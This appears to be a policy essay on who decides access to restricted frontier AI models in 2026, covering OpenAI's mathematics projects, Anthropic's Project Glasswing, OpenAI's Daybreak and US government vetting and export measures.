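Mathematics is one internal use that companies have been open about. In 2026, they repeatedly used unreleased models to work on well-known open problems and published the results. These projects give outsiders a rare view of how companies use models that nobody else can access.

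OpenAI started training a new internal model on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Four days later, it heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics questions worth $1 million each, had been solved. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it decided to try the model on all the open ones. About 10,000 copies of the model, working as agents, proved within 88 hours that the equations for fluid flow can break down, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026). They finished on 5 September, so OpenAI must have launched them within about a day of hearing the rumours.

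Those rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, who had been working together on related problems. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt only after hearing about their work. OpenAI offered to let him write the paper on its result but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

The speed contrasts with the Superalignment team's experience of asking for flex compute. The comparison is rough because OpenAI had far more chips by 2026, but it suggests that a company can find capacity in a day for a project its leaders want.

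It is less clear how much computing power OpenAI used to settle the $1M math problem. ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars, but ClawBeat is a news aggregator and its account is second-hand. Other projects were much cheaper. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems and stated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that the average one had taken the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that as $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which is at most what the company's 2026 compute budget covers in 45 minutes.

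Mathematics therefore displaced few other uses of compute, so the projects are little help in understanding how OpenAI divides its chips. They are more useful for understanding how it allocates early access and its staff's attention. The hypothetical audit office's job would cost about as much as the October project, so price alone cannot explain why a company would choose one over the other.

There are good practical reasons to start with mathematics. The problems are public, so nobody has to hand over confidential files, and the company's own staff can run the model without giving outsiders access. A computer can check many of the proofs, whereas when a model flags a supplier for rigging bids, someone has to investigate, and a mistake could ruin an honest business. Still, a company could avoid most of these difficulties by testing an unreleased model on old procurement cases with known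 outcomes.

### The mathematicians' objection and the companies' reasons

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Terence Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The winners accepted that AI could now solve major problems but objected to companies using them as a benchmark, because a solution is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding.

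The winners described famous problems as landmarks. A mathematician who solves one has usually found a new idea, which others spend years discussing and simplifying until students can learn it from a textbook. Companies, they argued, rush to announce solutions without separating out the new ideas or properly citing earlier work. Many "true/false" answers could then use up the problems without producing that understanding. They added that the people who control AI will largely determine whether it helps or harms the field.

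More than 7,000 people had signed the statement by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections "will not age well". He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but said mathematicians had already absorbed computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to master. He argued that they could learn to interpret a machine's work too. His argument addresses the worry about understanding better than the complaint about who sets the pace.

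OpenAI says it does this work because it wants to "empower scientists" and needs to test its models during development to build better tools for scientists. In October, it added that it was working to release the model behind the results and would fund workshops to help people understand those results. Google DeepMind offers a similar justification. Rives's *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative* describes AI as a way to augment mathematicians' creativity and names five research institutions as partners.

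Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write an earlier declaration on AI and mathematics, said AI laboratories were using mathematics "to attract investment" in "a competition to the death", according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). Tao appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before the declaration, but by September he was describing companies as focused on a race to build powerful AI "regardless of their actual value to society", as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (2026).

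OpenAI says it began work on Navier–Stokes partly because of rumours of other people's success, which gives the critics some support. It also cites a sudden improvement in the model, which is a reason to test it. Both motives probably played a part. Testing may have been the weaker one, since OpenAI could have measured the model on obscure questions but went first to the ones with a million-dollar prize.

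The protest changed how OpenAI reports its results. Ten days after the declaration, OpenAI announced that it was working with an independent advisory group of mathematicians, and it drew on the group's advice for the October release. It also published how many problems it had attempted. In August, it had given only the cost of its successes, and Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had pointed out that nobody could tell how many failures it had paid for. The group guides how OpenAI reviews and communicates its results, but OpenAI still decides which problems its unreleased models work on and whether they work on mathematics at all.

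## How are the first outside users of a restricted model chosen?

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented example of how a company chooses the first outside users of a restricted model. It began in April 2026 with partners Anthropic picked privately, and by October the company was taking applications under published rules.

### The first partners

Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners for Claude Mythos Preview. They were four makers of widely used software and cloud services (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), three suppliers of chips and network equipment (NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, and JPMorganChase. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, but the company did not name them.

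The list makes sense because billions of people depend on these companies' software. When Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, every small hospital and audit office that installs the update is safer. JPMorganChase, the only bank, fits this reasoning less well, though an attack on it could hurt a great many people. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, but their inclusion is weak evidence of favouritism because they would probably appear on anyone's list of the companies that keep the internet running.

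It was much less clear how anyone else could qualify. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) describes the selection as "a non-public process". Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic behind the scenes, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Applicants with good contacts at the company presumably had an advantage.

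Anthropic charged partners $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, about three times what Mythos 5.2 costs now. At that price, the reading for the hypothetical audit office's biggest job would have cost $2.5 million, compared with $800,000 now. Many partners may have paid much less, because Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. It also gave $4 million to organisations that secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

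### Why one American agency had Mythos and another did not

The National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, was among the partners Anthropic had not named, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks, power plants and other infrastructure, did not have the model, although the Commerce Department's AI testing centre reportedly did.

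Both articles rely on unnamed sources, and Anthropic and CISA declined to comment on CISA's lack of access. But later reporting is consistent with the articles. In June, a US official and a second unnamed person told Defense One that CISA had received full access about a week earlier, roughly two months after the launch.

None of this shows that Anthropic turned CISA down. The company had briefed the agency on what Mythos could do, and White House officials were negotiating access for civilian agencies in general. CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce, and Axios could not establish whether the turmoil had slowed the agency. Even after CISA got the model, the White House had not set clear parameters for using it, according to the official cited by Defense One.

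### Early results and 150 more organisations

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The company and its roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older Claude model. A partner bank used Mythos to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

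Most of these numbers come from the partners themselves. Anthropic's own scan of open-source software had more outside checking. Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical. Six independent security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed that 91% were real flaws but only 62% were high or critical.

Repairs came much more slowly. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down. Anthropic said in the update that it expected many more repairs soon and had probably missed some that maintainers had made unannounced. It also admitted that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing: AI Discovery Outpaces Open Source Patching Capacity* (2026), released in early June, put the totals at 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers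 and 97 fixed.

The backlog gives Anthropic a good reason to favour organisations with enough engineers to repair the flaws they find. It is also a reason to offer organisations without them help from staff, since a hospital with one computer technician would gain little from a list of 400 flaws.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The first group had included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that each new organisation had to meet the company's security requirements, and that a successful attack on any of their codebases could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most of them.

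That figure was the closest Anthropic had come to publishing a criterion, but it gave applicants little help in judging whether they would qualify. The company made the estimates itself, did not publish them, and applied the figure only to "most" partners. If applied strictly, it would also favour suppliers with customers around the world over national institutions. Most countries have fewer than 100 million people, so an attack confined to one such country's tax office or hospital network could not reach the threshold.

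Anthropic considered 200 organisations too few. It expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and said it would next prioritise essential infrastructure, important open-source projects and safety testers.

### How ENISA got access

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, waited five months for access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the agency to be given it, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI offered the European Commission one of its models while Anthropic was still under pressure to share Mythos, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported. At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU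 Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

The two sides then had to settle the terms. A source told Agence Europe that the European side needed a framework for keeping the access secure (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). Two weeks later, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. It lifted the restriction on 30 June, but at first only approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back. The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing it. ENISA may use the model only for defence and does not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

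The Next Web contrasts Anthropic's delay in giving ENISA Mythos 5 with GPT-6 Astra, which ENISA had within about a week of its release. This comparison is too favourable to OpenAI, because giving an agency a model that the company is releasing anyway takes less negotiation. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, is a better comparison. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had GPT-5.6-Cyber before it received Mythos 5. OpenAI seems to have been quicker, though Washington and Brussels caused part of Anthropic's delay.

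The Commission has not said whether political pressure made a difference. If it did, a hospital or audit office with no members of parliament to write letters for it would lack that advantage.

### From a partner list to an application form

In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's results to customers who could not use the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how a business customer can have the model scan its code and then receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The customer never gives the model instructions, which makes misuse harder. Anthropic also planned to put Mythos into other companies' security products, and it set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for securing open-source software, starting with a few large grants.

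In October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, which now cover Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, independent researchers | Teams that test defences by simulating attacks | Teams that test critical systems, such as power grids |
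| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What they must show | Identity, the work they do, basic account security | Also a professional record, background checks and stricter security | Also authority to test such systems, and why the middle tier is not enough |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None, because Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

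Applying for access is a big improvement on lobbying for it. A small hospital with a paid account can apply for the first tier and might have an answer by the end of the week. Customers pay the ordinary Mythos 5.2 price.

The rules are less helpful to applicants Anthropic rejects. An earlier October version of the same page listed five considerations that could count against an organisation: the nature of its work, whether Anthropic can verify it, the legal environment in which it operates, whom its work ultimately serves, and the tier it wants. The version that covers Mythos 5.2 omits the list. Anthropic promises applicants a decision or a request for more information, but does not promise reasons. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but the rules mention no appeal to anyone else. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole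 discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Early partners kept their advantage under the October rules. Glasswing members moved into the highest tier without new approval for current models, while newcomers to that tier face an in-depth review. An organisation that Anthropic chose privately in April could therefore skip that review, which is the hardest part of the public process.

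### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI announced its principles before Anthropic did. The first principle of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program was "democratized access", based on objective criteria and identity checks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. As at Anthropic, the early participants included a large bank, US Bank, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem*.

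OpenAI launched Daybreak in May. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as more open than Mythos but still carefully gated. According to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*, Daybreak has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds a model trained specifically for security work.

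By September, Daybreak had 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces", according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with Glasswing's membership, which is roughly a tenth of that number, because one organisation may have several workspaces and Blue's users do not necessarily get OpenAI's most restricted model.

A business that wants to join fills in a form and has its identity verified. OpenAI then runs internal "eligibility and suitability checks", according to *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. OpenAI's help pages list some of the factors it considers, including risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last of these is hard to reconcile with objective criteria, because a security company with 10,000 customers can easily show that it strengthens the ecosystem, whereas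 a small hospital mostly protects itself and its patients.

OpenAI's subsidies, by contrast, prioritise water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. On 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, which it wanted organisations to use within six months. At face value, the commitment is about 4% of OpenAI's half-yearly compute spending, based on its 2026 budget, and many times larger than Anthropic's credits. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that completing the form guarantees neither funding nor access.

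Organisations can also benefit indirectly. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), OpenAI named consultancies and security companies that use its models on behalf of clients, who do not get access themselves. EY, KPMG and PwC, which are on the list, audit many of the world's largest companies, but OpenAI admitted them for their security services, so their inclusion does not give public auditors a way to use the models to examine contracts.

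OpenAI tells applicants who fail verification to review the requirements and follow the instructions in the notice. In a forum post, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user says they lost access because of a fault that OpenAI had acknowledged. By the user's account, OpenAI told them to apply again, the new check found them ineligible, and support staff said they could not change the result. The account is unverified, but it illustrates why people want a way to appeal.

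### Promote, manage or deny

In June 2025, before either company had launched these programmes, policy researchers had worked out a general approach to the problem, which they called differential access. The aim is to give defenders a lead over attackers by controlling who gets AI models with strong hacking abilities, and it comes in three degrees:

- **Promote Access** suits low-risk models. The developer makes the model widely available and encourages defenders to adopt it, perhaps with subsidies or early access.
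- **Manage Access** suits riskier models. The developer checks who users are, gives the most trusted ones more capability and monitors what they do.
- **Deny by Default** is for models that could, for example, give a criminal gang the abilities of a national intelligence service. Only a few defenders get in, under strict security. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments may use the model.

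A developer first rates the model by its most dangerous skill, then decides what it wants to protect. It ranks possible users by criticality (how much would break if an attacker succeeded against them) and maturity (how safely and effectively they could use the model). Organisations that score high on both come first. Critical organisations with weak security teams also get priority, but they need extra help. Independent researchers and others who can find flaws in widely used software come next.

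Here is how the three approaches would probably treat a large bank, a small hospital and a public auditor.

| | Large bank | Small hospital | Public auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Uses the model at once | Can use it, but needs training and probably money | Can use it on contracts as well as its own network |
| Manage Access | Gets an upper tier after vetting | Gets a lower tier, or a security company uses the model for it | May get a lower tier for its own security; contracts depend on a safeguarded version |
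| Deny by Default | Has a good chance of a place | Benefits only when its suppliers repair their software | Gets neither the model nor help with contracts |

Mythos started close to Deny by Default and has moved towards Manage Access. The hospital is now much better off because it can apply for the model or buy a product that uses it.

Differential access ranks people by their value in defending computers, so an auditor looking for rigged bids fits the scheme badly at every stage. The auditor needs either a general version of the model with hacking blocked, as Fable provided in June, or a separate access route for other public work.

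### Should the company be the one to choose?

Speed is a strong argument for letting companies choose the first users. In June, Anthropic expected many competitors to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If a government had spent four months setting up a selection board, defenders could have lost a third or more of their head start. ENISA's experience suggests that setting up a board could well take that long or longer.

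The developer knows more than anyone else about what its model can do. It can watch how partners use the model and cut off those who misuse it. Keeping the list of partners short also reduces the risk of unauthorized access, since each new partner has passwords that a criminal could steal.

The paper on differential access had given examples of organisations that should get access first. They included seven of Anthropic's 11 launch partners or their products: Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Linux. An independent board might have chosen much the same list. But the paper also put CISA and the NSA in the top group, and only one of those agencies had the model in April.

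These arguments are stronger for a quick private decision in an emergency than for a permanent system. Writing down the criteria need not take months, and Anthropic published fairly detailed ones in October. A company can keep its partners' names secret for security reasons and still explain how it ranks them. Knowing how well a model finds flaws is also not enough to decide whether a hospital in Portugal matters more than a bank in Ohio.

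Critics of company selection object first that nobody outside the company has agreed to its view of what is important. An American company may think first of the software that American companies make. A government elsewhere might consider its own cybersecurity agency the obvious first choice, and people disagree about which governments deserve such help at all. Any selector, public or private, would have to make such judgements, but voters or a parliament could eventually replace a public one.

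The lack of an appeal is easier to defend while a programme is changing every few weeks. A hearing for each rejected applicant would take up staff who could be vetting the next one. Being able to reapply after a week helps an applicant who was missing a certificate, but not an organisation that Anthropic understood and still ranked too low, which may not know what to argue against.

Early access also favors large incumbents. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access let them improve those products before smaller competitors could. Axios called the AI companies "kingmakers" for this reason, and noted that selective access also lets AI companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone. The usual reply is that large suppliers pass the protection on to their customers. That helps a hospital that already uses CrowdStrike, but not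 a start-up trying to compete with CrowdStrike, and the hospital may pay more if the start-up fails.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* compares options for who should set access tiers. Developers can set them quickly, but no independent party verifies their decisions. Regulators have more authority, but they are slow and their rules are crude. The paper recommends an independent body that would publish the criteria for each tier and the evidence applicants need. This would address much of the complaint about criteria, although applicants in the same tier could still compete for limited places.

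A company could also keep choosing partners itself in the first weeks and let an outside body review its refusals afterwards. The review would come too late for some applicants, but it would not delay anyone already admitted. Anthropic has gone further in one respect, by involving the US government before it admits anyone new to its highest tier. That is also the only tier for which it sets no target decision date.

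## When does a government decide who gets access?

President Donald Trump took office in 2025 promising to free AI from government constraints. By May 2026, his White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, partly because Mythos Preview was so good at finding software flaws, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June, despite any objections officials had to expanding it. That day, Trump signed an executive order on reviewing new models, and four more steps followed within two months.

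| Date | What the administration did | Legal basis | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Issued Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to submit models for review | The president's general authority | No expiry date |
| 12 June | Barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | Ended on 30 June |
| 26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol | None stated | Ended with a broad launch in July |
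| 14 July | Launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws | The June order, with no statute named | Terms for companies unpublished |
| 31 July | Completed the framework for reviewing models | The June order, with no statute named | Complete but unpublished |

### What the executive order asks for

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can volunteer a model for this process. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and can "collaborate with the Federal Government" to choose those partners.

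The order uses the word "collaborate" without establishing who has the final say if, for example, a company wants to admit a hospital group and officials prefer a bank. It does direct agencies to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. That is a better start for small institutions than Glasswing's first partner list, but the purpose is still cybersecurity rather than auditing.

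The order also includes a promise to industry that nothing in its section on releasing models authorises a compulsory licence or advance approval. But the law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the review period and the partner tier "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". The promise also covers only powers created by that section. The order does not change the powers that agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

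### The ban on foreign users

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the department ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from anyone who was not a US national. The ban covered security specialists in allied countries and foreign employees of American companies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic suspended both models for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly tell which of them were US nationals.

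According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and relied on an export-control power that nobody had ever used to restrict access to an AI model. This is one side's account, since the complaint is a court filing by a non-profit that later sued the government.

Officials cited national security. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who also works for an AI security company, replied that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the decision had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The government may have had classified evidence that neither Stamos nor the customers who lost access could assess.

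Oddly, the government eased the ban on the more dangerous model first. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies, roughly 100 organisations according to Quartz (2026). Fable 5, the public model, stayed offline until Commerce lifted the controls on both models four days later. This order makes some sense if the aim was to control who used the models, since officials could vet 100 organisations but not the public.

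### GPT-5.6 Sol's first customers

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 Sol publicly on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released the model to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. Altman called the change "bad news" when he announced it.

Accounts of the government's role differ. An Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne describes the 20 as customers approved by the administration. OpenAI's statement, quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Under that description, officials could have simply read the list, or they could have removed names from it.

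OpenAI said that the model did not cross its own risk threshold, but it also cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason to release it gradually. It objected to the process and did not want it to become "the long-term default". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing who got access "company by company", with "No law. No process. No oversight."

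In early July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. Both statements could be accurate, because an official can tell a company that the government has no objection without issuing a licence. But a company that has just watched a competitor lose two products in 90 minutes will probably wait for that assurance before launching.

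The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the Anthropic ban "an implicit threat" to every developer and says the arrangement is effectively a licensing system. The technology-policy group FAI reached much the same view in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited release. Neither group shows that OpenAI agreed out of fear, and the company has not said so. It may also have wanted good relations with a large customer.

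### Did officials approve the partner lists?

Under the June order, Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse launched on 14 July, coordinates the search for software flaws, checks that the flaws are real and helps to distribute repairs. According to Stanciuc's *Gold Eagle* (2026), the Treasury, the Pentagon and CISA take part, along with infrastructure companies that the government did not name. The order gives the clearinghouse no role in deciding who may use a model.

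Three days after the launch, CNBC cited two unnamed people who said the Trump administration was now dictating which organisations got new models (reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies for access. By one account, future releases would need explicit government approval of each company's partners, which left the future of Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak in doubt.

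A White House official, also unnamed, denied this, telling CNBC that meetings and testing were voluntary and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". Other outlets soon repeated the story, sometimes with more confidence. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) presented government approval as an established requirement, but it relied on CNBC's reporting, as did Quartz's article.

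The government provided better evidence in October, when it had to describe its records to Protect Democracy. It listed 28 messages to AI companies that identified trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The first was dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release and the partial return of Mythos 5, and the last was dated 17 September. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House.

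It seems, then, that companies proposed partners and officials cleared them. At least for some releases, this matches what CNBC's sources said much better than it matches the denial. The sources may still have been wrong about Gold Eagle, since the lists went to a different office. The records don't show whether officials ever rejected a name, or what would have happened to a company that ignored the officials.

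Officials had begun clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework that was supposed to govern the process.

### The framework and the "trusted partners"

The administration presented the completed framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August. The companies agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the public could not read it. The government would share the details only with participating companies, according to three people cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

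Other developers had to rely on reports. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would not cover open models, which anyone can download. However, the government had largely left open-source developers out of its preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A large company that has read the rules can plan a release around them, but a start-up cannot be sure that its next model is exempt.

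Organisations that wanted to become trusted partners were no better informed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but outsiders did not understand how the programme worked. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

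There are sensible reasons for some of this secrecy. A developer who knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. Criminals who wanted the model could use a published partner list to choose which organisations to break into. But neither is a reason to withhold a general statement of who may apply, what officials look for and which law allows them to decide.

Protect Democracy asked for that kind of information on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It wanted the framework's text, Gold Eagle's terms for companies, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes, but not the classified tests or thresholds. When the agencies produced nothing, it sued four of them on 1 September.

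The two sides reached an agreement that month, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October, the government replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. The framework takes up seven of those pages.

Part of the government's case looks weak. It withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. Yet in August, a White House official defended keeping the framework private by saying that unclassified material need not be public. The government may have classified some of it later, or may be relying on its other exemptions, which cover confidential advice and information shared for cybersecurity. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these exemptions.

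In its reply, the government listed only one record on legal authority, a draft executive order from 24 May, which it withheld as privileged. It listed no terms of participation for Gold Eagle.

The government withholds the partner names as confidential business information because companies supplied the customer lists. OpenAI, as a private company, has no duty to answer a freedom-of-information request. An audit office whose application was rejected therefore could not find out from either OpenAI or the government who had been chosen over it.

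The Wall Street Journal reported that in June officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### What remains in force

In early December, no export order kept the public from using Fable 5, and Glasswing and Daybreak both still existed. The companies take applications through their own forms, as they did before CNBC's report. For most customers, the government's role in deciding access is now either hard to see or gone.

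The government has the most influence over access to the newest and most dangerous models. The executive order still provides for reviews before release, and the government's list of records shows that officials were clearing partners until at least mid-September. Anthropic's October rules also require the company to review applications for its top tier with the government. Nobody outside the process knows how often officials object.

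Gold Eagle's position is less secure because companies that report software flaws to it rely on a 2015 law that protects them from being sued for sharing that information. The protection was due to expire on 30 September, and the Senate had voted to extend it only until 11 December. A senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the protection. Protect Democracy argued that Congress should see how the clearinghouse worked before deciding whether to renew it.

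In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before the UK's AI Security Institute tested them, "because they’re American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

### Can a supplier set limits on a government?

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government wanted the model and it was the company that wanted to restrict its use. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that talks broke down early in 2026 over uses in classified settings. Anthropic had sought assurances that Claude would not control autonomous weapons or help with mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

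The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work within a day of the government's action against Anthropic.

The government's security argument is that Anthropic can influence how its models behave even after selling access to them. A commander who relied on Claude during an operation would not want Anthropic to change it or refuse a task. The democratic argument is that Congress and the president decide what the armed forces may do, so Anthropic, which nobody elected, should not add its own conditions.

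Anthropic's supporters can reply that sellers normally set terms and buyers who dislike them go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. Declaring the company a security risk is much harsher than refusing its terms. Awkwardly for the government, the Pentagon's own NSA was also reportedly using Mythos Preview while the label was in place.

Courts have ruled differently on two versions of the designation, which were made under different laws. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) reports that this ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to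 rehear the case.

The two rulings can both be legally correct, since a government may have a genuine security concern in one decision and an unlawful motive in another. But the lesson for other suppliers is that a company can win a free-speech case and still carry the label.

Anthropic's proposed ban on mass surveillance would have given Americans some protection that Congress had not asked the company to provide. But a supplier that is free to set such terms could also forbid an audit office from using its model to investigate the supplier's own government contracts.

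### Is an elected government the better chooser?

A government has several advantages over a company. It can see intelligence about foreign attackers, it doesn't need to favour customers who pay well, and voters can remove it. In *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht treats the security case as serious. Hawks consider the unrestricted spread of powerful AI intolerable because they believe it will strengthen the state's enemies, while others find the likely government controls almost as alarming. He thinks the government's moves so far reflect scrambling more than malice.

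Even the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of Trump, accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. It objects to a president exercising this power alone and in secret.

That objection bears directly on the democratic argument, because voters can punish a government for giving a bank priority over a hospital only if they find out, and Congress can change the rules only if it knows them. The administration has not named a statute that authorizes the review framework, and the June order expressly creates no right to enforce it in court. Neither the government nor Anthropic offers rejected applicants a proper appeal, but Anthropic currently publishes more of its rules than the government does.

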